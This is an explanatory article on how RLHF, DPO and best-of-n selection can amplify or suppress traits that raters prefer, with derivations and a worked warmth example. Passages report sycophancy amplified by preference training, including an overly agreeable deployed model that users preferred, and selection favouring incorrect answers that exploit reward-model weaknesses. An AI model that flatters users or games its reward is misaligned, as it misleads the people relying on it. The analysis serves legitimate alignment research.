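# Does preference-based training amplify the traits that raters prefer?

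## What does it mean for preference training to amplify a trait?

Preference-based training is a stage in making a language model, a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. People compare the model's responses, and an algorithm then adjusts the model so that it gives more responses of the kind they chose. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. Developers use preference-based training because most people can pick the more helpful of two replies, even though hardly anyone could write down a formula for a helpful reply.

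Raters' choices reflect more than helpfulness, though. Raters may prefer long answers, answers that agree with the user, or answers that favor one side of a political question, and training passes some of that preference on to the model. If six in ten raters prefer one kind of answer, the trained model might give that kind six times in ten, nearly always, or only occasionally. Here, a *trait* is any property that a response can show or lack. *Amplification* means that the trained model shows a trait more often than some baseline, and much confusion comes from not stating the baseline.

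### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) has an example we will use throughout, in which the trait is warmth. A user writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. One possible reply bluntly tells them to practise a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other begins with sympathy, suggests a single run-through and one or two points to get across, and tells them to rest.

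*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, using what became the standard recipe. They began with GPT-3, a general text predictor, and trained it further on answers that hired contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model could answer questions in a usable way. Preference training starts from this model, which also serves as the *reference model*, a fixed baseline for measuring how far later training moves the model. Suppose it answers the panicking presenter warmly 30% of the time.

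Next come the comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues had a team of about 40 contractors, and showed them between four and nine responses to a prompt at a time. Ranking four responses yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36. From these pairs the researchers fitted a *reward model*, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score. What connects choices to scores is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which assumes that the log-odds of preferring response A to response B equal the difference of their scores:

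P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If raters choose the warm reply 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the fitted gap between the two replies' scores is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. If they choose it 90% of the time, the gap is about 2.2. Only the gaps between scores matter because, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predicted choices. A high score also doesn't show that a reply is good, since it only had to beat the alternatives the rater saw, which may all have been poor.

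In the last stage the model writes replies to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the model's parameters so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The scores are trustworthy only for text of roughly the kind that raters compared. Push the model far enough from that and it may produce repeated phrases or strings of odd characters that happen to score well. Developers therefore subtract a *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The model's training goal becomes

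average score − β × (divergence from the reference model)

where β is the penalty weight. A small β makes departures cheap, and so means stronger optimisation. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use this penalty as of 2026. For a feel of its size, pretend that the model can give only the two replies above. Moving warmth from 30% to 50% then costs a divergence of 0.09, and moving it to 99% costs 1.14, more than twelve times as much.

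Two simpler methods aim at much the same result. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which drops the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. Each step raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference model, and the steps are larger for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. In theory, DPO has the same optimum as KL-penalised reinforcement learning, because that optimum has a closed form from which the DPO objective can be derived. *Best-of-n selection* is simpler still, and consists of drawing n replies from a model, scoring them and keeping the top one. Lambert stresses that this leaves the model itself unchanged, since the selection is done anew for each question.

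### Four frequencies

We need four numbers to say whether a trait has grown, and compared with what. The table gives invented values for the warm reply.

| Quantity | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rater share | Raters who would themselves answer the presenter warmly | 60% |
| Preference share | Comparisons in which raters choose the warm reply over the blunt one | 60% |
| Starting rate | Warm replies from the model before preference training | 30% |
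| Trained rate | Warm replies from the model after preference training | 50% |

Did training amplify warmth? Against the starting rate it plainly did. The model is warm 20 percentage points more often than before, an increase of two thirds. Against the raters it did not, because the model is still colder than they are, whether one goes by how they would write or by what they choose. A before-and-after test would report a large rise, and the report would be true. But a critic who inferred from it that the model now exaggerates its raters' taste would be mistaken: it began well short of that taste and has covered two thirds of the distance. (Percentage points are only one way to express such gaps, and the choice of statistic can change the impression.)

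If instead only 40% of the raters would answer warmly themselves, but as a group they still choose the warm reply 60% of the time, the same trained rate of 50% is above the rater share and below the preference share. The model is then warmer than its raters but less warm than their choices favor.

People often prefer in others a trait that they lack. A terse person can see that a frightened person needs a kind word, and someone who never uses bullet points may be glad to receive them. People can also prefer that others lack a trait they have themselves. For example, a rater with firm political opinions might pick the reply that takes no side. The instructions may even require raters to judge on someone else's behalf, as when Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to infer what the user who wrote the prompt wanted.

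Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers seldom make clear what kind of judgement they want from raters. Raters may be standing in for the designers and choosing as the designers would. They may be giving evidence, either about a fact or about what their community thinks. Or they may have the authority to decide, as a representative sample of the public. A rater in the first role should set personal habits aside, and one who is asked whether most people would find a reply offensive is reporting on other people. The rater share and the preference share are most likely to match when raters choose for themselves and want a machine to do what they would do in its place. Those are strong assumptions, and a study that measures one share does not also measure the other.

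One difficulty with the preference share is that traits often occur together. The warm reply in the RLHF Book is about 48 words long and the blunt one is 24, and the warm one also gives more specific advice. A rater who chose the warm reply may have wanted the advice or mistaken length for care. Training on that choice can make a model's replies warmer, longer, or both.

It is also unclear what a figure of 60% describes. It could mean that six raters in ten always choose the warm reply and four never do, or that every rater chooses it six times in ten. Single comparisons look the same in both cases. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the usual approach, which assumes one fixed probability for each pair and treats disagreement as noise around it. The contractors who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so they differed on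 more than a quarter of comparisons. Averaging away those differences loses nothing if they were noise, but it could lose a minority's preferences if some of them came from raters with consistent tastes of their own.

### Imitation and reward

A trained model can overshoot its raters because of a difference between two kinds of training goal.

The first stage of the recipe, learning from written answers, is imitation. Suppose that 60% of the contractors' answers to anxious users are warm, and that the model gives a warm answer with probability q. Its average loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

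−0.6 × ln q − 0.4 × ln(1 − q)

This is lowest at q = 0.6, where it comes to 0.67. At q = 0.95 it is 1.23, because the model then pays heavily for each of the blunt answers that it had nearly ruled out. A perfect imitator therefore reproduces the frequencies in its data, minorities included. (Real models only approximate this.)

The result changes when training maximises a score instead of minimising a loss. The warm reply scores 0.41 more than the blunt one, so a model that is warm with probability q scores, on average, 0.41 × q more than a model that is always blunt. This average is highest at q = 1. With a majority of 51% instead of 60%, the gap shrinks to 0.04, but q = 1 is still the best policy. The size of the gap reflects the size of the majority, but maximising the score discards that information. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of these methods,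 states the general result that, without a KL penalty, the optimum puts all probability on the single top-scoring response.

The penalty softens this by holding the model near the reference model, which may be far from what the raters prefer. In the example, it holds warmth near 30%, and no term in the training goal targets 60%. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that maximising expected reward creates the pressure towards a single outcome, and the penalty only opposes it. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) concludes that RLHF and DPO "vastly" overrepresent the majority when a population has conflicting tastes. The reference model can also work against a popular trait. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that a reply to which the reference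 model gives zero probability stays at zero, however many raters would have liked it.

In principle, training should therefore amplify a trait above its preference share when the penalty is weak, the training runs long enough, and the model already shows the trait some of the time. Getting the 50% in the worked case would require a fairly strong penalty or stopping the training early. How often real models exceed the preference share has to be measured.

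Whether overshooting is a fault depends on the trait. Rafailov and colleagues use the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about it, but nobody wants the model to assert it in half of its answers. Similarly, a developer would rather have rare good code than a representative sample of the code people write. In such cases, preference training is meant to keep the model from copying human frequencies. Always giving the warm reply is harder to justify, because some of the raters who chose the blunt reply were not making a mistake. They like to be spoken to that way, and so do some users. A reward model assigns the same gap of 0.41 whether the 40% who chose the other reply are wrong or just have different tastes.

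### A few raters and a great many users

Ouyang and colleagues said that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and themselves. They checked whether this group's preferences were unusual and found little sign that they were. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. In a separate experiment, reward models predicted the choices of raters outside their training group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters inside it. These results are more reassuring about overall quality than about contested traits, because the new contractors came from the same vendors and the researchers said that inputs on which people disagree needed more work.

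A modest lean is worth worrying about because of scale. A nervous presenter who asks ten friends for advice may hear six kind replies and four brusque ones, while ten nervous presenters who ask the same heavily optimised model may all get replies in the same tone. One adviser's quirks normally reach a few people and are offset by the different quirks of other advisers. A model that advises millions has the same lean in every conversation, so its quirks aren't offset in this way.

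Ordinary testing may also miss the problem. Lambert describes an excessively agreeable model that OpenAI reported on in May 2025. The model did well on the usual benchmarks, and users preferred it in side-by-side trials. Expert testers said it "felt off", but OpenAI had no deployment test that tracked flattery. Rater approval was unlikely to reveal the problem, because any trait that spreads through preference training is one that raters tend to like.

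Outsiders are in an even worse position. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no developer of an open model had released a full set of human preference data together with the methods used to collect it, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of the data behind the latest models comes from people and how much from other AI systems. Anyone with access to a chatbot can estimate the trained rate by sampling its replies. But the rater share and the preference share usually have to come from another source, such as a public survey or a different group of raters, and the people in it may not resemble those whose choices shaped the model.

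## Why can a modest majority among raters become near-certainty in the model?

A weak KL penalty can turn a preference share of 55% into a trained rate of almost 90%, even if the data are sound and the algorithm works perfectly. The penalised training goal has a single best solution, which can be calculated from the starting rate, the preference share and the penalty's weight, β.

### Deriving the optimum

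Suppose again that the model can give the panicking presenter only two replies, one warm and one blunt. Write s for the starting rate of warmth, q for the trained rate and Δ for the gap between the two scores. Apart from a constant, the training goal is

q × Δ − β × [q × ln(q/s) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − s))]

The expression in brackets is the KL divergence. Raising q adds score at a steady rate, but the penalty climbs more and more steeply as q moves away from s. The best q is the point where a little more warmth would gain exactly as much score as it costs in penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

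Δ = β × [ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(s/(1 − s))]

So training shifts the log-odds of a warm reply by Δ/β. Under the Bradley-Terry model Δ is itself a log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the preference share. Substituting this and removing the logarithms leaves

trained odds = starting odds × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell prove an equivalent formula as Proposition 3.1 of *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. Real models choose among many more than two replies, but the same calculation works with the added condition that all the probabilities sum to one. Each reply then has a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(score/β), and the odds between any two replies still follow the formula above. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the derivation line by line.

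At β = 1, the formula multiplies the starting odds by the raters' odds once, just as one piece of evidence updates a prior belief. At β = 0.1, it multiplies the starting odds by the raters' odds ten times, as if ten independent surveys had each found the same majority. The table shows the trained rate for a model that starts at 50%.

| Preference share | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
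| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, a range in which small majorities among raters become large ones in the model. For the presenter's model, which has a starting rate of 30% and a preference share of 60%, the optimum at β = 0.1 is 96% warm. The trained rate of 50% in the earlier table would be optimal only at a β of about 0.48.

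### Why DPO leads to the same place

DPO never maximises a score, so it may seem exempt. Raheja and Pochhi set out the substitution that connects it to the formula. At the optimum, a reply's score equals β times the logarithm of its trained probability divided by its reference probability, plus a constant that is the same for every reply to the prompt. That constant cancels when two replies are compared. The predicted log-odds that a rater prefers the warm reply are then

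β × (trained log-odds − starting log-odds)

DPO adjusts the language model until this prediction fits the raters' choices. It uses the same loss as imitation, but it matches β times the shift in the model's log-odds to the raters' preferences, rather than matching the model's own frequency to them. A preference share of 55% corresponds to log-odds of 0.2. With β = 0.1, the model's log-odds have to shift by 2 to fit, which raises a frequency of 50% to 88%.

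The equivalence holds only at the optimum. Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO's penalty does not restrain the model before it gets there, and that DPO tends to overfit when preferences are deterministic. The overfitting follows from the formula, because if a dataset contains a single judgement on a pair of replies, the observed preference share is 100% and the log-odds are infinite. The loss keeps falling as training pushes the rejected reply's probability towards zero. The model can learn that the real figure is nearer 55% only from similar pairs on which raters chose differently.

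### When a trait stays below its preference share

Sharpening does not always carry the trained rate past p, because the starting odds still count. The trained rate exceeds the preference share when

starting odds > ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β − 1)

With p = 55% and β = 0.1, the right-hand side is (45/55)^9, or 0.164, which corresponds to a starting rate of about 14%. Suppose that 55% of raters like a reply that first asks the presenter what the talk is about, and that the reference model asks this 1% of the time. The optimum is then 7%, which is seven times the starting rate but still far below 55%. If the reference model asks 5% of the time, the optimum is 28%.

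The threshold starting rate falls sharply as the majority grows. At β = 0.1, it is 41% for a preference share of 51%, but only 2.5% for a share of 60%. A weaker penalty also lowers it. At β = 0.01 and a preference share of 55%, the threshold is a few in a billion. So a popular trait stays under-represented mainly when the majority is slim, the trait is rare to begin with, and the penalty is not very weak. The same arithmetic can leave an unpopular trait over-represented. If raters choose replies with a trait only 45% of the time but the reference model shows it in 90% of replies, the optimum at β = 0.1 is 55%, which is a sharp drop but still above the preference share.

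### A perfect reward model does not remove the bias

The penalty keeps the model from always giving the response that 51% of raters prefer, but Xiao and colleagues show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that a bias remains even when the reward model represents the raters' preferences perfectly. Earlier researchers had blamed skewed outputs on reward models that were too simple or had too little data. A better reward model improves only the estimate of p. The formula still includes the starting odds, which come from the model before any preference training.

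Xiao and colleagues give the example of people who prefer apples to oranges by 70% to 30%, and a language model that expresses the preference as 90% to 10%. This can happen even at β = 1, the value at which an evenly balanced reference model would lead to the raters' split. If the reference model already favours apples 79% of the time, the optimum is 90%. If it favours them 30% of the time, the optimum is 50%, and the raters' majority preference is lost. Replacing the KL divergence with other measures of distance in the same mathematical family does not remove this dependence on the reference model.

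In the extreme case, the trained model practically never gives the replies that a minority prefers, which Xiao and colleagues call *preference collapse*. They trace it to reference models that already strongly favor some replies over others. They drew two replies to each prompt and compared the probabilities that the reference model assigned to them. The split was very often close to 0% against 100%, while the reward model's preferences between the same replies were much more even. They suspect that length is responsible, since a reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of each word or piece of a word in it.

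This finding is weaker evidence about traits than it looks, because one particular text can be far more likely than another even when the model's mix of traits is balanced. The warm reply in the RLHF Book's example has about 24 more words than the blunt one. If each extra word had a probability of one half, the warm reply would be about 17 million times less likely than the blunt one. The model could still be warm 30% of the time, because there are so many ways to write a longer, warmer reply.

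A small β can cause collapse even when the reference model is evenly balanced, as the 80% row of the table shows. At β = 0.1, the reply that one rater in five would choose appears about once in a million conversations, which no user could distinguish from never. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that no response's probability falls to exactly zero if the reference model gives every response some probability, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. The proof is correct, but it only rules out collapse in the strict sense, where a response's probability reaches zero.

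### Does the penalty cause the sharpening?

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes it to maximising the expected score. The formula supports the second view on this point, since a stronger penalty (a larger β) always means less sharpening. Raheja and Pochhi list overly strong penalties as a cause of collapse, but under their own version of the formula, a strong penalty could lead to collapse only if the reference model were already narrow.

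Slocum and colleagues still make a good point about the KL penalty, which uses a single weight, β, to reward both variety and text that is likely under the reference model. A developer who wants the model to match the raters' proportions needs enough weight on variety, which means β = 1, but that setting also keeps the model close to its starting habits. Lowering β to let the model improve also reduces variety. They propose soft preference learning, which gives each part its own weight.

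GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, study the target that a model would reach if training succeeded completely. They find that, at the settings developers commonly use, this target puts nearly all the probability on one high-scoring kind of response. At β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, a score advantage of 0.1 makes one response more than 10^43 times as likely as another that was equally likely before training. More computing power or a better algorithm would only bring the model closer to that target, since each step of training reduces the model's divergence from it.

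They also show that when two responses have equal scores, the ratio between their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. This qualifies an example from Slocum and colleagues, who argue that when people hardly care which of two synonyms a sentence uses, the optimal model will still pick one of them nearly every time. If people are completely indifferent, the model keeps the reference model's mix. If the reference model uses both synonyms equally and people prefer one 51% of the time, that synonym's share rises from 50% to 60% at β = 0.1. The model picks it nearly every time only when β is near 0.01.

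### From the formula to real training runs

Xiao and colleagues argue that stopping training before the optimum, as developers do, can reduce the bias but not eliminate it, because the training target is itself biased. If the right figure for warmth is 60%, a model moving from 30% to 96% will pass through it. But the model will reach the right figure for other traits or prompts at other times, so no single stopping point suits them all.

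Near-certainty about one trait also requires little divergence, since moving a trait from 50% to 100% takes only 0.69. When Xiao and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a fairly small model from Meta, with standard RLHF at β = 0.1, they reported a final divergence of 0.05. If that figure is for whole replies, a trait that began at 50% cannot have risen beyond about 66% on average. But the entropy they report next to it, 0.92 for replies of about 131 tokens (words or pieces of words), makes sense only as an average per token. If the divergence is also per token, the total for a whole reply is six or seven, which is enough for near-certainty on several traits at once.

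β itself is a less solid number than the formula suggests. According to the RLHF Book's lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, the first work to apply RLHF to language models did not fix β. It fixed a target for the divergence, and a controller raised β whenever the model strayed too far. The lecture also shows a run with β = 0, though its scores came from automatic checks of answers and not from raters. With β at zero, how near the model comes to total collapse depends on when the run ends.

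Rescaling the scores has the same effect as changing β, since only the ratio of the two matters, and many implementations rescale. *DGRO* (2025) describes how Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1 model, normalises scores within each group of replies to a prompt. This usually means subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose a group has equal numbers of warm and blunt replies and nothing else affects the score. The normalised gap is 2 whether the original gap was 0.04, from a 51% majority, or 1.4, from an 80% one, so a bare majority pushes the model as hard as a large one. Other differences between the replies would weaken this effect, but where developers normalise this way, the formula cannot be relied on to give the right answer with their stated β.

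The two-reply example is simplified, because a trait covers many responses with different scores. Slocum and colleagues extend their result to many options by assuming that a single set of scores describes how raters choose among all of them. Each option's probability is then proportional to its reference probability times s^(1/β), where s is the share of people who like that option best. In their hypothetical survey on how to reduce income inequality, four answers receive 55%, 20%, 15% and 10%. If the reference model gave all four equal probability, training at β = 0.1 would raise the leading answer to more than 99.99%.

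That result treats each answer as one response. When a trait covers a whole class of responses, the best-scoring ones affect the outcome far more than the class's average score does, and the outcome can reverse. Suppose a model is warm half the time before training and all its warm replies score 0.2. Nine in ten blunt replies score 0, but one in ten contains an excellent tip and scores 0.5. Raters prefer a random warm reply to a random blunt one about 54% of the time. But at β = 0.1 the optimal model is warm only 32% of the time, because training makes the blunt replies with the tip much more common. The share of comparisons a trait wins is therefore enough to predict its rate after training only if scores vary about as much among responses with the trait as among those without it.

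Training could also narrow the model's outputs further than the optimum does. A real network cannot represent every distribution, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when it cannot represent the target, a small β drives it towards a handful of safe outputs. The argument concerns pass-or-fail rewards and does not estimate the size of the effect.

Whether sharpening misrepresents the raters depends on how much of their disagreement is noise. If most of it is, amplification works like a majority vote that filters out mistakes. Slocum and colleagues accept this defence in part, noting that much of the disagreement between raters in HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, is probably random noise. They put that disagreement at 37%. But if 88% of raters truly favoured warmth, raters would have to choose against their own taste in about 43% of comparisons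 to bring the preference share down to 55%. If the disagreement comes instead from 45% of raters who consistently like bluntness, the model gives the blunt replies they prefer 12% of the time.

Experiments support the direction of the prediction better than its size. Slocum and colleagues applied DPO at β = 0.1 to a version of Mistral-7B, a small open model, and found that its confidence on two multiple-choice tests became less accurate, as expected from sharpening. They did not compare its answer rates with those given by Proposition 3.1. Xiao and colleagues measured how far Llama-2-7B's relative preferences between pairs of replies departed from the reward model's. At β = 1 the average divergence was 2.23, as large as if the model always preferred replies that the reward model would favour only 11% of the time. But the optimum also departs from the reward model, so this figure does not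 measure how close training came to the optimum.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested a prediction in a toy problem with two high-scoring regions. The reference model favoured the region with the lower score, and according to the formula, the preference should switch at a β of about 0.13. As predicted, the optimised models favoured one region at 0.15 and the other at 0.10. This is good evidence for the mathematics in a setting where the researchers wrote the reward function and no human rated anything. A comparable test for a contested trait in a language model would need the starting rate, the preference share, the real scale of the scores and the trained rate, all from the same run. Neither Slocum and colleagues' tests nor Xiao and colleagues' comparison with the reward model combines all four.

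## What does best-of-n selection do to a trait, and when does a trait shrink instead?

Best-of-n selection has no penalty weight and does not change the model's parameters, so we can calculate its effect on a trait without knowing how close a training run came to its optimum. The trained rate here is how often the highest-scoring of the n replies has the trait.

### Every warm reply above every blunt one

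Suppose the reward model scores every warm reply above every blunt one. The user then gets a blunt reply only if all n draws are blunt. With a starting rate of s, that happens with probability (1 − s)^n, so

trained rate = 1 − (1 − s)^n

| Starting rate | n = 2 | n = 8 | n = 32 | Draws needed to exceed 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 99.6% | over 99.9999% | 3 |
| 30% | 51% | 94% | 99.999% | 5 |
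| 5% | 10% | 34% | 81% | 32 |
| 1% | 2% | 8% | 28% | 161 |

If raters choose the warm reply 80% of the time, and selection always picks a warm reply when one is drawn, a model that starts out warm in 50% of its replies exceeds the raters' rate with three draws, reaching 87.5%. A model that starts at 5% needs 32 draws to exceed 80%. Selection shrinks a trait that lowers a reply's score. If every reply with the trait scores below every reply without it, the trained rate is s^n, where s is the starting rate and n is the number of draws. A trait that starts at 90% then falls to 43% with eight draws and to 3% with 32.

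The formula does not include the preference share because selection uses only the order of the scores. The warm reply ranks first whether 51% or 80% of raters prefer it. By contrast, the result of penalised training depends at least partly on the size of the majority. For a model that starts at 50% warm replies, penalised training produces the same rate of warmth as best-of-8 at β = 0.25 if 80% of raters prefer warmth, and at β = 0.036 if 55% do.

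### One rater or the average of many

The overshoot depends on whether a single rater or a reward model selects the reply. If a model's replies are warm 50% of the time and it draws two, both are warm a quarter of the time and both are blunt another quarter. In the remaining half, a single rater picks the warm reply 80% of the time, so the total is 25% + 40% = 65%. A reward model that has averaged many raters' choices picks the warm reply in every mixed pair instead of 80% of them, which raises the total to 75%.

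More candidates widen the gap between a noisy rater and the reward model. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses a selector that picks each candidate with probability proportional to e^(score/λ), where λ controls how random the choice is. With two candidates and λ = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model, so the selector can represent a noisy rater. As λ approaches zero, it becomes ordinary best-of-n. As n grows with λ fixed, it approaches the optimum of penalised training at β = λ. A noisy rater choosing from eight candidates would pick a warm one 77% of the time, and this figure would approach the preference share of 80% as the number of candidates grew. With eight candidates, the reward model picks a warm one 99.6% of the time.

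Real people may not choose among eight replies in quite this way, but the result is similar if their disagreement comes from fixed tastes. If eight raters in ten always want warmth, two always want bluntness, and a randomly chosen rater picks from eight candidates, the reply is warm just under 80% of the time. Whether raters disagree at random or because of fixed tastes, selection by individual raters keeps the minority's taste in the output, while selection by the averaged reward model removes it.

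### What decides the direction

Reward models seldom separate two kinds of reply so cleanly. When some blunt replies outscore some warm ones, we need a more general rule. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) provides one that covers both penalised training and best-of-n. The paper is about sycophancy, but its theorems hold for any trait.

Both methods multiply the reference model's probability of each reply by a weight that rises with the reply's score. For the optimum of penalised training, the weight is proportional to e^(score/β). (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the penalty weight, so their formula has β × score in the exponent.) For best-of-n, it is n × U^(n − 1), where U is the share of the reference model's own replies that score no higher than this one. If we scale the weights so that they average 1, then Theorem 1, on penalised training,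 and Theorem 3, on best-of-n, take the same form:

change in the trait's rate = covariance, under the reference model, between the trait and the weight

A covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. For a trait that a reply either has or lacks, it comes to

s × (1 − s) × (average weight with the trait − average weight without it)

In the clean case above, s = 50% and the warm replies fill the top half of the ranking, so their U averages 0.75, while the blunt replies average 0.25. With two draws the weight is 2U, so the average weights are 1.5 and 0.5. The change is 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.5 − 0.5), or 25 percentage points, which matches the table.

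The factor s(1 − s) appears because selection can change a trait only when the draws differ in it. Two draws from a model that is warm half the time form a mixed pair 50% of the time. If the model is warm 5% of the time, only 9.5% of pairs are mixed, and in the rest the selector's choice can't affect warmth. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident of its answer, whatever the user believes, barely becomes more sycophantic. This protects a rare trait under weak selection, but strong selection can still make the trait common, because the average weights also depend on s. In the clean case with 32 draws, a model that starts at 5% gains 76 points, whereas one that starts at 50% can gain at most 50.

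For penalised training with a large β, the rule becomes simpler still. The weight is then almost a straight line in the score, and the change is approximately

s × (1 − s) × (average score with the trait − average score without it) / β

Theorem 2 follows from this approximation. If the covariance between trait and score is positive on average across prompts, sufficiently weak optimisation makes the trait more common.

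Best-of-n can't be made arbitrarily weak, since the smallest step is from one draw to two. With two draws, a trait grows if replies with it outscore replies without it in more than half of mixed pairs, whatever the average scores are. A trait can pass this test and still have a lower average score. Suppose that blunt replies all score 0 and that 95% of warm replies beat them in 60% of comparisons, while the other 5% contain an insult and lose 9,999 times in 10,000. Raters prefer a random warm reply to a blunt one 57% of the time, but the insults pull the average warm score slightly below the average blunt score. Shapira and colleagues prove in general that this can happen. Very weak penalised training would therefore reduce warmth. In this example, the reduction disappears once β falls below about 26, which is hundreds of times the usual settings, because training soon makes the insults too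 rare to matter. Best-of-2 immediately raises the share of warm replies from 50% to 72%.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether average scores predict in practice if best-of-n will increase or decrease sycophancy. They took prompts in which a user states a mistaken belief and sorted them by whether agreeing or correcting replies had the higher average score. They then ran best-of-n with a different language model. Sycophancy rose with n on prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. This result was partly to be expected, because the same reward model's scores were used for both sorting and selection. But the prediction could still have failed if the second model's replies had not ranked the same way, or if the highest-scoring replies had not come from the group with the higher average.

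### When a favoured trait shrinks

In the previous section's example, warm replies all score 0.2, one blunt reply in ten has an excellent tip and scores 0.5, and the other blunt replies score 0. Blunt replies therefore have the lower average but also the highest scores. Warm replies win 90% of mixed pairs by score, so best-of-2 raises the share of warm replies from 50% to 70%, and best-of-4 raises it to 77%. But a blunt reply with a tip beats any reply without one, and larger samples are more likely to include one. The share of warm replies falls to 49% at n = 14, 19% at n = 32 and below 1% at n = 100.

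The same reversal occurs in penalised training. As β decreases, warmth peaks at 58% when β is about 0.28, returns to its starting rate when β is about 0.15, and falls to the 32% we saw at β = 0.1. Shapira and colleagues prove that weak optimisation can raise a trait above its starting rate and strong optimisation can suppress it whenever replies with the trait all have the same score, and the other replies have a lower average score but include a small fraction that score higher.

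The reversal doesn't require a special kind of reply, either. A difference in spread is enough. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, penalised training shifts the log-odds of the trait by

(difference in average scores) / β + (difference in variances) / (2β²)

where both differences are the figure with the trait minus the figure without it. The second term grows faster as β falls. Suppose warm replies average 0.2 more than blunt ones, but have a standard deviation of 0.3 against 0.4. Raters prefer a random warm reply about 55% of the time. At β = 1, warmth rises from 50% to 54%, but at β = 0.1 it drops to 18%. The change of direction comes at β = 0.175, which is weaker optimisation than developers typically use. A trait that makes replies reliably decent can therefore lose to one that makes them erratic.

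*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about how selection affects correctness. When scores follow a bell curve, incorrect answers can be selected over correct ones despite a lower average score, if their scores vary enough. Whether more draws help depends on which group dominates the very highest scores, and the paper proposes a test for when further sampling is likely to do harm. Experiments with synthetic data and scores from real reward models were consistent with the theory.

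Whether we should welcome a reversal depends on why the top replies score so highly. In the warm example, they contain a good tip that raters would value. The incorrect answers score highly because of a weakness in the reward model, and drawing more replies only makes such answers more likely to turn up.

### Selection and training at the same distance

To compare the two methods fairly, we need to let each move the model equally far from its starting point. For best-of-n, researchers long used the formula

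divergence = ln n − (n − 1)/n

which gives 0.19 for two draws, 1.20 for eight and 2.50 for 32. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the better one with probability 1 − 1/2^n, and the true divergence never exceeds 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, while the formula grows without limit.

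The divergence formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same reply twice in n draws, as is usual for long replies. It is poor for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", where Beirami and colleagues found it loose by around 20 draws. Best-of-8 on long replies produces a divergence of about 1.20, but a trait such as warmth that starts in 50% of replies can account for at most 0.69 of it. The rest comes from selecting among the warm replies for other features that the reward model scores highly.

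*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) compares best-of-n with the highest win rate that any method could reach at the same divergence from the reference model. The win rate is the chance that a method's reply outscores a fresh reply from the reference model. For best-of-n this is n/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to score highest and best-of-n selects from n of them. The optimum has the same form as penalised training, with each reply's rank U in place of its score. The win rate of best-of-n is less than one percentage point below the optimum, and the gap is largest at n = 2.

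This is a strong result about win rates, but it doesn't determine how often each reply appears. Beirami and colleagues consider a model that gives its worst reply 30% of the time, its middle reply 60% and its best reply 10%. Best-of-4 returns the best reply 34% of the time and the worst 0.8%. The optimal method at the same divergence would return them 41% and 4% of the time. Both have a win rate of about 72%. A trait found only in the best reply would therefore be noticeably more common under the optimal method, and a trait found only in the worst reply would be about five times as common. The result also doesn't cover average scores. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives a three-reply case in which the best reply is rare and scores far above the others. Because selection ignores the size of that lead, best-of-n stays well below the best achievable average score until n is about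 50.

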